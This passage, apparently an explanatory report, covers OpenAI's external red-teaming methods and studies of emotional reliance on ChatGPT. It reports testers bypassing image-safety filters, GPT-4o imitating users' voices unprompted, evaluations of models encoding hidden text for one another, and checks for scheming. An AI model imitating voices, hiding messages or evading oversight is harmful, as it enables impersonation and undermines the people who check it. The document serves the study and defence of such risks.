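# Michael Lampe's research at OpenAI: external red teaming and the emotional effects of ChatGPT

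## Who is Michael Lampe, and how does OpenAI use outside testers?

Michael Lampe is a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and a co-author of three papers on how its AI models might harm people. The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which Pamela Mishkin also co-wrote, describes how the company tests its models with outside experts. The other two papers concern people who turn to ChatGPT for comfort or company, and OpenAI staff wrote both with researchers at the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses real conversations and user surveys, while *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomized trial. Lama Ahmad and Sandhini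 Agarwal, both of OpenAI, co-wrote all three papers.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* by Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023) lists Lampe as lead for evaluations of privacy and personal information, and also under overreliance analysis, adversarial testers and system card work. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the image-reading version of GPT-4, lists Lampe under policy research. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists Lampe as a core contributor on preparedness, safety and policy. OpenAI also credits Ahmad, Lampe and Troy Peterson with the external red teaming of o1, its reasoning model. Because these credits record only roles, the arguments in the papers belong to all their authors jointly.

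Red teaming is a structured search for what could go wrong with a system, in which people, or increasingly other AI models, try to make it misbehave. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from Prussian officers of the early nineteenth century, who used blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy, through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI development. Red teaming is external when the testers come from outside the company. Developers often report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its risks, tests and safeguards.

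In ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a single model takes in speech and answers in speech. Phang and colleagues explain that the older voice feature transcribed the user's words, passed the text to a text model and converted the answer to audio. A model that handles sound directly can also produce audio problems that a transcript will not show.

### How a campaign works

OpenAI has brought in outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for doing so. First, outsiders find risks that nobody had listed, particularly when a model gains a new ability or starts working in a new medium. Second, they stress-test safeguards. Testers of the DALL-E systems found that a class of visual substitutes could get past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened them before release. Third, some testers know things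 about regional politics, law or medicine that a technology company doesn't. For o1, scientists judged how well the models could develop protocols for biology experiments. Fourth, outsiders provide an independent assessment, which Ahmad and colleagues expect to strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is the only reason they give without an example.

OpenAI calls one scoped testing effort a campaign, which has four steps. The company chooses the testers, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them an interface with instructions and a format for their notes, and turns what they send back into data and evaluations.

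Choosing testers begins with threat modelling, a structured attempt to identify and rank what might go wrong. OpenAI's staff generally do this first, since they have seen the early test results and know what abilities to expect. Ideally each area of testing comes with questions ("risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"), which the testers may then refine or add to. Priorities differ by product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that a model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading images and to bias in how the images represent people. According to the paper, the right mix of testers by profession, age, gender, location and language will also vary from model to model.

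The version that testers see limits what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| What testers get | What it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model without safeguards | A view of emerging abilities, early enough to inform training | The model is harder to use and less helpful, behaves unlike the product, and takes extra engineering to provide |
| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Tests of refusals and of abilities that later training adds | The safety profile still differs from the product's |
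| An unreleased model with safeguards in the model and in the system around it | Tests of some system-level protections as well | Policy enforcement and misuse detection may be missing |
| The released product | Tests of the whole system, including enforcement and connected tools | The public already has access |

Early access gives a company more time to act on what testers find, but the model they test is less like the one users will get. A fault found in an early snapshot can still influence training. It may also disappear in the next version, in which case the tester has worked on a problem that no user would have met. A company has to test more than once to get both some time for fixes and some realistic results.

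Testers' instructions depend on the campaign's purpose. In an exploratory campaign, they often get open-ended guidance and can try what they like. In a more structured one, the instructions specify the subject areas, the threats to consider and the form of the answer. Testers may also receive a description of the model and its existing safeguards "to the extent appropriate", which lets the company decide how much to tell them. Direct programming access lets testers run many prompts by script, the consumer app comes closest to what a user would experience, and a purpose-built feedback platform can show several answers side by side. For each finding, a tester typically records the prompt and the model's response (or the whole conversation), the kind of problem, a risk rating and the reasoning behind that rating.

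### From a tester's finding to a repeatable test

OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example in the findings and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they can write a new one or change what they want the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, and in the procedure they describe, the company decides.

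Human testing is slow and expensive, and a model may change a week after testing ends. Lampe and his co-authors therefore want each campaign to produce automated evaluations that OpenAI can run cheaply on later versions. Their fullest example is DALL-E 3, in which a language model turns the user's request into a prompt for the image generator and can refuse a harmful request or rewrite it into a harmless one. Testers exploring the system freely found gaps involving images prone to spreading misinformation, sexually explicit material and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers' own, then used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether the language model had refused or sufficiently rewritten each prompt that violated policy.

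This turns a limited set of human discoveries into a much larger test, though perhaps not a much broader one, because the synthetic prompts are based on what the testers happened to try. GPT-4 also writes the additional prompts and marks the results, so a kind of harm that it fails to recognise could be left out of the prompts and overlooked in the results. The authors do not report how often the classifier was right.

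The case of the copied voice led to a safeguard as well as a test. While testing GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI saw rare instances of the model imitating the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with uncovering this behaviour. Voice imitation can be used for fraud and impersonation, and users don't expect it from an assistant even when no one intends harm.

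OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that used only preset voices, recorded with actors, and by building a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks it if the speaker does not match the chosen voice. The company tested the classifier on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on samples of other preset voices and of human speakers. Recall, the share of real deviations that the classifier caught, was 1.0 both in English and in other languages. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. A false alarm cuts off a legitimate conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this might happen more than necessary when people were not speaking English.

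The classifier achieved perfect recall on OpenAI's own test set for what the company calls "meaningful deviations". OpenAI stated that the model itself still had a tendency to imitate, and the protection is to end the conversation when this happens.

Some findings lead to new questions rather than fixes. For example, testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in certain formats, and OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could disguise a passage and another recover it.

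Automated red teaming may take over part of the search. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, the announcement that accompanied the white paper on 21 November 2024, describes training one model to attack another, with one reward for attacks that succeed and another for attacks that differ from earlier ones. The second reward addresses automated attackers' known tendency to repeat familiar strategies or produce novel ones that fail. People remain useful where nobody yet knows what to measure, as was the case with a talking model in early 2024.

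### GPT-4o and the remark about a last day

More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. According to OpenAI, they together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. In the first of four phases, ten people tried early versions in single exchanges of text and audio. In the second, 30 tested versions with early safeguards and image input, some of them in longer conversations. In the third, 65 examined improved safeguards. In the fourth, 65 used near-final models in real time through Advanced Voice Mode on an iPhone, while the earlier groups had used an internal tool.

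OpenAI tested more than once, starting with an unfinished model and moving towards something close to the product. More testers took part as the model neared completion. Ten outsiders saw the model early on, when their findings could most easily have influenced its training.

Their brief included what the system card calls emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things that lack them. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that might indicate a bond with the model. The system card gives one example: "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these instances seemed benign but called for research into longer-term effects. It said social relationships with an AI might help lonely people but might also weaken healthy relationships with other humans.

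This is weak evidence. OpenAI didn't say how many such remarks it saw, and it drew them from both internal user testing and red teaming, so readers can't tell from the card whether the remark about a last day together came from an outside expert or an OpenAI employee. A tester whose access was about to expire might have meant the words literally. Testers whose job includes looking for emotional attachment may also talk to a model differently from ordinary users. The observation did raise the question of whether users become dependent on a chatbot, but red teaming is poorly suited to answering it because dependence would presumably develop over weeks of ordinary use.

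OpenAI said in the system card that it intended to study emotional reliance further. Three months later, in the white paper's appendix of suggested test areas, Ahmad and colleagues asked whether a model is more able or willing to form emotional attachments, a question they placed under persuasiveness. The two studies with MIT then examined emotional reliance directly, and Phang and colleagues drew partly on data from the GPT-4o red teaming to build their EmoClassifiers, a set of prompts that a language model uses to label emotional cues in conversations.

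### What the authors concede

Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations of external red teaming. Findings become outdated because models and products keep changing after testing ends. The work takes too much time and money for smaller organisations. It can harm testers, who must think like adversaries and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned for members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Information about a newly discovered attack is dangerous, so a company has to control who learns of it. Early access gives an unfair advantage to testers with their own research or business interests. And as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

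OpenAI's public announcement listed only three of these limitations: findings that become outdated, dangerous information and the rising demand for expertise. The cost, the harm to testers and the unfair head start appear only in the white paper. OpenAI may have left them out to save space, but all three concern how red teaming affects people and competitors, and someone who read only the announcement would think that red teaming's difficulties are mostly technical.

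The paper's conclusion contains a further admission, that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". A threshold here is a level of risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must act. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it had only thresholds it had written itself, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. It committed the company to holding back any model that crossed the threshold for "high" risk until safeguards had brought the score down to "medium". Emotional reliance was not among the four categories, so no threshold applied to the testers' remarks, however worrying they might have been.

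### Who chooses, who acts, and who is independent

Outside critics raise the same problems and others. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, their report for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They ask whose interests the testing protects and who gets to define bad behaviour in a model. They also object that the public events only let people evaluate existing systems, with no direct say in those still under development. They recommend involving the public in more ways than prompting, and examining both the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it.

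The white paper largely supports the critics' point about scope. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities, and the company chooses the testers and decides what access they get. It has a fair reason for this, since insiders know things about an unreleased model that outsiders cannot. But if insiders overlook a risk, or would rather not examine it, it will be found only if a tester goes beyond the assigned areas. Ahmad and colleagues accept part of the point and call for more work to bring public views into decisions about how models should behave. They also thank Blili-Hamelin for advice on the paper, so the two sides were evidently in contact.

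Majumdar and colleagues object more sharply to the timing. They argue that red teaming in its older sense challenges a plan's assumptions before anyone carries it out, starting with whether AI is the right solution, and that testing a finished system comes too late for this. They want red teaming to run from a system's conception to its retirement, and to consider how people and organisations will use the model as well as what it outputs. They cite the white paper to support their view that red teaming cannot cover AI risk on its own.

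The complaint fits GPT-4o only in part, because ten testers worked on versions still in development. But none of the tasks in the system card involved asking whether a chatbot should speak in an expressive human voice at all, and that decision may matter most for emotional reliance. Majumdar and Pendleton also belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which co-produced the Data & Society report, so the agreement between the two critiques counts for less than it would if they were independent.

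Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation should track each issue, rank it, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problems. Without that loop, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". OpenAI's handling of the copied voice meets this standard, since the public can follow the case from discovery to safeguard to measured result. But OpenAI selected that example, and it does not publish a full list of what testers reported and how it responded to each report, so an outsider cannot tell whether the voice case is typical.

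It is also unclear whether testing by invitation can be as independent as OpenAI hopes. The testers do not work for OpenAI, and many have professional reputations to protect. But the company selects them, and early access is valuable enough that the white paper lists it as a source of unfair advantage. Testers who value that access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. No evidence has emerged that this softened anyone's findings on GPT-4o, though such an effect would be hard to observe. OpenAI states in its credits that taking part is not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies, which protects the testers' reputations but also confirms that they had no vote on the release.

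Alongside the red teaming, two outside organisations that evaluate AI models, METR and Apollo Research, were already assessing GPT-4o more independently. METR tested it on 86 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning covertly evading human oversight to reach a goal. Both organisations worked with OpenAI after it had released the text version of GPT-4o to the public.

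By November 2025, OpenAI was giving external testing a prominent place. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. This is narrower than the open exploration of the GPT-4o campaign. An assessor checking a claim can show that OpenAI is wrong about a risk it has named, but may miss a risk that nobody has thought to make a claim about, as nobody had for the imitated voice.

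## How much emotional conversation takes place on ChatGPT?

OpenAI could not tell from the remark about a last day together how often ordinary users talk to ChatGPT in this way. It needed to look for signs of emotion in a very large number of real conversations, and it wanted to do so without having staff read them. In late 2024, Phang and colleagues therefore labelled conversations automatically and surveyed users. Their platform study was observational and did not change the product.

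Lampe and his colleagues distinguish affective use from affective cues. Affective use means turning to a chatbot more to find comfort, manage a mood or express feelings than to get information or finish a task. An affective cue is a sign in a particular exchange that emotion is shaping it. Transcripts contain only cues, so researchers have to infer why someone used the chatbot. For example, a person may thank ChatGPT warmly for fixing a spreadsheet without having come for company.

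### How the classifiers work

EmoClassifiersV1 has 25 classifiers, each with its own prompt. Five top-level classifiers run first and screen the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. Twenty narrower classifiers follow. Twelve check the user's messages for signs such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or a preference for it over friends. Six check the assistant's messages for behavior such as claiming to be sentient or making clingy demands. The last two check exchanges between user and assistant for behavior such as adopting a title like "girlfriend".

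Each narrower classifier belongs to one or more top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them gives a positive result. Otherwise the software records a "no" without checking. This saves a lot of computation, because many conversations contain hardly any emotion, but it also means that a mistake by the top-level classifiers can make the narrower results wrong. For example, if they find nothing emotional in a chat about recipes, the software will record that the chat contains no pet name, even if one appears in the middle.

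The "Pet Name" prompt is one of the simplest. The labelling model decides whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey", "sweetie" or "baby". It receives part of a conversation with the last message tagged, and it labels only that message, using the earlier ones as context. It must answer yes, no or unsure. In the paper's example, a user calls ChatGPT a best friend and the assistant replies "Neat!" The right answer is no, because the assistant used no pet name. Other classifiers, such as the one for affectionate language, cover the user's declaration of friendship.

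The general instructions exclude requests for images and for help writing stories. Some definitions are narrower than their names suggest. For example, "Expression of Desire" includes an assistant saying it wants the user to keep talking, but not one saying it hopes the user has a great day.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of example conversations but do not report error rates. Their other evidence is that the labels agree with users' survey answers. They treat the labels as descriptive statistics about users and don't expect them to describe individual conversations precisely. OpenAI released the classifier prompts in an open-source repository, *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025), so outsiders can try them on their own conversations.

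The second version, EmoClassifiersV2, has 53 classifiers. Each has clarifying criteria and an internal validation set, and some have alternative wordings of the same question. There is no top-level screen, so every classifier runs on every conversation. Because this takes much more computation, the authors used this version only on the conversations from the randomized trial.

### Why long conversations attract false positives

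In its basic form, EmoClassifiersV1 labels messages one at a time and counts a conversation as positive if any label is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and that its errors are independent. A conversation of 10 messages then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and a conversation of 100 messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100). Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error could produce some of the pattern the authors were looking for.

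They propose a correction. Let N be the number of labels in a conversation, m the number that are positive, and K the number in a conversation of standard length. Instead of scoring 1 for any positive label, they calculate the chance that K labels drawn at random from the N would include at least one positive:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance of drawing no positives. A conversation with fewer than K labels keeps its basic score of 1 or 0. With 20 labels, one of them positive, and K set at 5, the score is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25, instead of the 1 the basic method gives. With four positives among the 20, it is about 0.72, so a recurring cue keeps most of its weight. But a real cue that occurs once is discounted as much as a single mistaken label. When the authors tried the formula on the trial data, the heaviest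 users' scores fell somewhat and the overall pattern held. They report uncorrected scores in most of the paper.

For the platform study, they used a variant in which the model classified a whole conversation in one query. There is no longer a separate chance of error at each message, so the calculation above does not directly apply. Longer conversations may still produce more errors because they contain more text that could be misinterpreted, but they did not measure the size of this effect.

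### The heaviest users of voice

The platform study compared power users with control users. Power users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day, and they stayed in that group until the study ended. The control users were a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users, so they were not typical ChatGPT users either.

OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and no human reviewed the text. That is about 12 classifications per conversation, roughly half the full set of 25. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's joint announcement with the MIT Media Lab, reports "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to refer to classifications rather than conversations.

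In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website offered both groups a survey of 11 questions. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from controls. Ten questions asked how much people agreed with a statement, such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", and the last asked whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of each group held these views. Power users also expected to be slightly more upset if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed.

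These answers come from people who chose to fill in a survey, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. People who are fond of ChatGPT may be more likely to respond, but those embarrassed about relying on it may close the pop-up. The survey also appeared only on the web, although OpenAI had first offered Advanced Voice Mode only on mobile devices. People who talked to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the website couldn't answer, and they may well include some of the most attached users.

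The transcripts showed larger differences than the survey. Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and triggered some of them more than twice as often. The authors give pet names, expressions of desire and demands as examples of these larger gaps. All three concern the assistant's messages, so some of the widest gaps were in how ChatGPT spoke to power users. An observational study cannot show whether these users asked for such talk or whether ChatGPT's way of talking helped make them power users.

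Phang and colleagues then narrowed the power users to about 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, and calculated how often each of them triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most of these users triggered it in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The rate became substantial only in the top tenth, and for a few people it passed 50%. Users who had written custom instructions for ChatGPT had much the same distribution as those who hadn't. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who most often sought support may not be the ones ChatGPT most often called by a pet name.

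In the announcement, OpenAI concludes that emotional engagement is "rare in real-world usage". This is probably right as a share of conversations. The study concentrated on voice users, especially the heaviest, and even most of their conversations contained few cues. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so something that affected one user in a thousand would have affected 400,000 people. Those people would barely change an average across the platform, which is why the authors urge other researchers to study the most engaged users separately.

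### Friendship and change over time

About 400 people answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English, so the researchers could compare their answers with their transcripts. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the top-level classifiers more often. They also expressed affection, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. ChatGPT used more pet names and relationship titles with them.

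This is the main public evidence that the classifiers measure something real, because labels that were mostly noise would not correlate with what people said about themselves. But it does not show how many individual labels are wrong. A classifier could miss half of all emotional conversations and still produce the same correlation. The 400 people are also a small group, selected in two ways.

The researchers followed power users for up to three months to see whether cues became more common. For each user and classifier, they calculated the daily share of conversations with the cue and fitted a straight line to those shares. They did this only for people with at least 14 days of use, about half the group. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small number of users showed a rise.

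The flat and falling lines are some evidence against the idea that heavy use generally makes people more attached. However, users entered the group on a day when they used ChatGPT exceptionally heavily, after they had already formed a habit. The measurements would therefore miss any early growth in attachment, and some decline from a peak is likely anyway. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this way of enrolling people may bias the results. They also could not tell whether ChatGPT caused the increase in cues among some users or whether something in those users' lives did, such as a bereavement or a new job.

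### Voice and text

The researchers compared voice with text in a separate, anonymised sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones.

Emotional cues were slightly more common in the older voice feature, which read out a text model's replies, than in Advanced Voice Mode. This counts against the idea that a human-sounding voice brings out emotion, which was roughly the researchers' hypothesis when they chose to study Advanced Voice Mode. They suggest that people had not yet got used to the newer feature. Another possibility is that people who want company choose to talk instead of type. The researchers came to favour this explanation after the randomized trial, in which participants did not choose whether they got a voice.

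The classifiers also worked from written transcripts, even for spoken conversations. Transcripts don't capture a sob or a tender tone, so the comparison may understate how emotional the voice conversations were.

### Why other studies give different figures

In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming published a much broader study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It classified a representative sample of conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. It also sorted messages by intent. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% were "Asking", 40% "Doing" and 11% "Expressing", a category for messages that neither seek information nor request a task.

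The 1.9% is consistent with the platform study because the two measure different things. Chatterji and colleagues gave each message one topic out of 24. If a user who has just lost a job writes about feeling worthless and asks for help with a cover letter, the message may well count as writing. EmoClassifiersV1 could label the same conversation for vulnerability, self-esteem and sharing problems together. A whole conversation can also count as affective because of one sentence, even one written by the assistant. Finally, Chatterji and colleagues sampled ordinary users, while the platform study sought out the heaviest users of voice.

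According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT’s most searched* (2025), the economists counted scenarios with an "AI girlfriend" under games and role play, which made up another 0.4%. The 1.9% therefore doesn't include those scenarios.

An independent study suggests that most emotional conversations are mixed, like the cover letter example. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Using a version of the economists' intent classifier, they found that "Expressing" had grown to about a fifth of conversations in each country by early 2026. One of the researchers read 100 of these conversations per country and found that hardly any were purely emotional. People described a symptom, a relationship or a religious worry and then asked for something,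 and the personal detail made the answer useful.

That fifth is too high as a measure of emotional conversation. One of the authors labelled 194 conversations by hand and found that only 35% of those the classifier had marked as "Expressing" belonged in that category, though the classifier had caught 78% of the conversations that did. If these rates held for the whole collection, a measured 20% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. This is only a rough estimate because the hand-labelled sample is small. Still, automatic labels can differ considerably from a human reading, and Phang and colleagues have published no comparable figures for their own classifiers.

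Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found a trend that the platform study did not. Between people's first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart, the share of "Expressing" rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and increased for 81% of users. Perhaps people learned that ChatGPT gives better answers when they explain their circumstances, or newer models lead them to disclose more. The two results are compatible, because the platform study's three months may be too short to see a change that takes a year or two, and people can tell a chatbot more about themselves without becoming attached to it.

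Their data also show that an English-only analysis, like that of Phang and colleagues, would leave out a larger share of personal conversations than of practical ones in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In India, 69% of "Expressing" conversations were in English, against 89% of "Doing" conversations, and the other two countries had smaller gaps in the same direction. Most of the difference came from the subjects people discussed, not from people switching languages when they became emotional. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

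### Privacy and consent

The software that labelled the conversations returned only the labels and kept none of the text. OpenAI linked the labels to internal user identifiers, which it needed to follow users over time. It linked survey answers to the same identifiers, then matched power users' answers with their labels but analysed control users' answers only as a group. Phang and colleagues state that they did not use the identifiers to bring in any other information about these people.

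This keeps researchers from reading what users confide. But the company still has a record, for each power user, of how often that person's conversations suggested loneliness or dependence, which many people would consider sensitive in itself. The authors write that they followed OpenAI's policy on user data, but they don't mention asking separately for permission to label the conversations. The precautions also limited the research, because without reading the conversations, nobody could check whether those with the most cues were cries for help, jokes or role play.

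They were stricter about experiments on emotional well-being. They thought users should know about these experiments and opt in to them, particularly when researchers are looking for harm. An observational study records what people would have done anyway, but an experiment might give a lonely person a warmer or colder chatbot and make that person worse off. Experimenting on ordinary users was also difficult because OpenAI did not know basic facts such as their gender or previous experience with AI, and could not tell them which tasks to do or which voice to use. For these reasons, the researchers needed volunteers to find out whether ChatGPT changes how people feel.

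## Did using ChatGPT change people's loneliness in the month-long trial?

On average, volunteers in the randomized trial were less lonely after four weeks of using ChatGPT than at the start. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they would have become less lonely without it. The researchers instead compared different ways of using ChatGPT, varying whether people typed or talked, how expressive the voice was, and what they discussed.

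Fang and colleagues changed their answer between versions of their paper. In March 2025, they reported that voice had some advantages over text, but that these faded with heavy use. In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they report that neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. In both versions, they report that people who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes.

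### What the volunteers did

OpenAI and MIT designed and ran the trial together, and Lampe co-authored the paper. They recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service for finding research participants, and 981 completed the study. The researchers gave each person a ChatGPT account, asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who finished. An outside ethics board approved the study, and participants consented to having their individual data analyzed.

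The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Text users had no access to Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers instructed the model to be "formal, composed, and efficient" in the neutral voice mode and to keep its emotions in check. In the engaging voice mode, they told it to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's.

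The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of three daily tasks. One group received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Another received practical ones, such as how to budget and save money. The third could talk about anything. The three modes and three tasks made nine conditions, with an average of 109 people and at least 99 in each.

People assigned to a voice mode could also type, because the researchers had no way to turn text off. Participants could use their accounts freely after the daily task, and ChatGPT could remember earlier conversations, so two people in the same condition might have had quite different chatbots by the fourth week. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial.

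Before the trial, the researchers registered two questions: whether outcomes would differ between the modes and whether they would differ between the tasks. Registering questions in advance makes it harder to search the results for a difference and then claim to have been testing for it from the start. Neither question was about how much time people spent with ChatGPT.

### The four outcomes

The researchers measured well-being with four existing questionnaires, averaging the answers within each.

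| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | Meaning of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | The person feels more isolated |
| Socialization | LSNS-6, a short version of the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | The person is more engaged with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | The person feels more need for the chatbot and more distress at separation |
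| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | The person shows more preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control |

The socialization scale measures how many relatives and friends people keep in touch with, can confide in and can call on for help. It therefore reflects the size of someone's support network more than the time they spend with other people, and that network may not change much in a month. The dependence scale comes from research on human relationships, where one sign of dependence is intense longing for a partner.

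Participants answered the loneliness and socialization questions before they started, but first answered the other two questionnaires at the end of the first week. Any attachment to ChatGPT that formed within days would therefore have counted as part of the starting point rather than as a change.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

Participants decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so heavy and light users may have differed from the beginning. If researchers had randomly assigned the amount of use, the groups would have been similar on average in everything else, and researchers could have attributed later differences to usage.

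Most people stayed close to the minimum. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1.01 to 27.65. Over 28 days, that is about two and a half hours for the average participant and nearly 13 hours for the heaviest user. Phang and colleagues found that the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most were most often in the condition with the engaging voice and no set task.

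These times are estimates. The researchers could have measured voice use from the length of the recordings, but they had no equivalent for text and wanted one method for both. They counted the whole gap between messages as use if the next message came within a minute, and counted 15 seconds if it took longer, so a reply that took two minutes to type added only 15 seconds. When they tested this rule on voice conversations, it broadly tracked the true length but tended to underestimate it. They expected it to underestimate text use further, because people often type long messages with several questions.

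Using regression, Fang and colleagues found that spending more time on ChatGPT each day was associated with more loneliness (a coefficient of 0.03), less socialization (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04). Each coefficient is the predicted change in the outcome when daily time rises by one unit and the other factors in the model stay the same.

These figures are changes per standard deviation of daily use, a measure of how widely people's times were spread around the average. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above the average is predicted to score 0.10 higher on the five-point dependence scale, about the same as answering one of its nine questions one step higher. For loneliness, the predicted difference is about a quarter of a step on one of eight questions.

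These differences are small, though an average can hide larger ones among a few people. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by usage, socialization fell significantly in the highest tenths, while dependence and problematic use rose significantly. They report no such trend for loneliness, so the evidence linking heavy use to loneliness is weaker than the evidence linking it to dependence.

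### Did voice help?

In the March version, people using either voice were less lonely, less emotionally dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. The advantage shrank as use increased. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

The calculation can be sketched like this:

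final score = a + b × voice + c × time + d × (voice × time) + other factors

Here "voice" is 1 for someone with a given voice mode and 0 for someone with text. Because the researchers measured time as a distance from the average, b is the gap between voice and text for a person with average use, and d is how much that gap changes when use rises by one standard deviation. For loneliness, a negative b and a positive d would mean that voice users are less lonely than text users at average use, but lose that advantage as use rises.

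The assigned mode may have affected how long people talked, in which case holding time constant undoes part of the randomization. Suppose most text users stop after five minutes, while an engaging voice keeps most people talking for eight. Text users who talk for eight minutes are then unusually keen, while voice users who do so are typical. If lonely people are keener on talking to a chatbot, those text users will be lonelier than the voice users even if the mode has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Holding time constant would also hide any harm that a voice did by keeping people talking longer.

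The researchers' time estimates could bias the result in the same direction. If they underestimated text use more than voice use, a text user had actually spent longer than a voice user with the same recorded time. Since longer use went with worse outcomes, voice would look better than it was.

It is safer to leave time out and compare everyone assigned to one mode with everyone assigned to another. The revised paper's finding that the conditions had no significant effects is therefore more credible than the earlier account of voice. Even the March version's separate analysis of weekly measurements found no significant effect of voice or task.

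One regression table in the March version is also inconsistent. It lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom (the number of rows of data minus the number of quantities estimated from them), which is impossible with only 981 rows. Five rows per person and nine estimated quantities would give exactly 4,896 (5 × 981 − 9). This might be a harmless error in the table. But if the analysis repeated each person's final score five times and treated the copies as independent, the uncertainty would have appeared less than half as large as it was, and some results would have seemed significant when they weren't.

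The mode may make a small difference even though the trial found no significant effect. Each mode had about 327 people. By a rough calculation, comparing groups of that size would probably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one.

### Personal conversations

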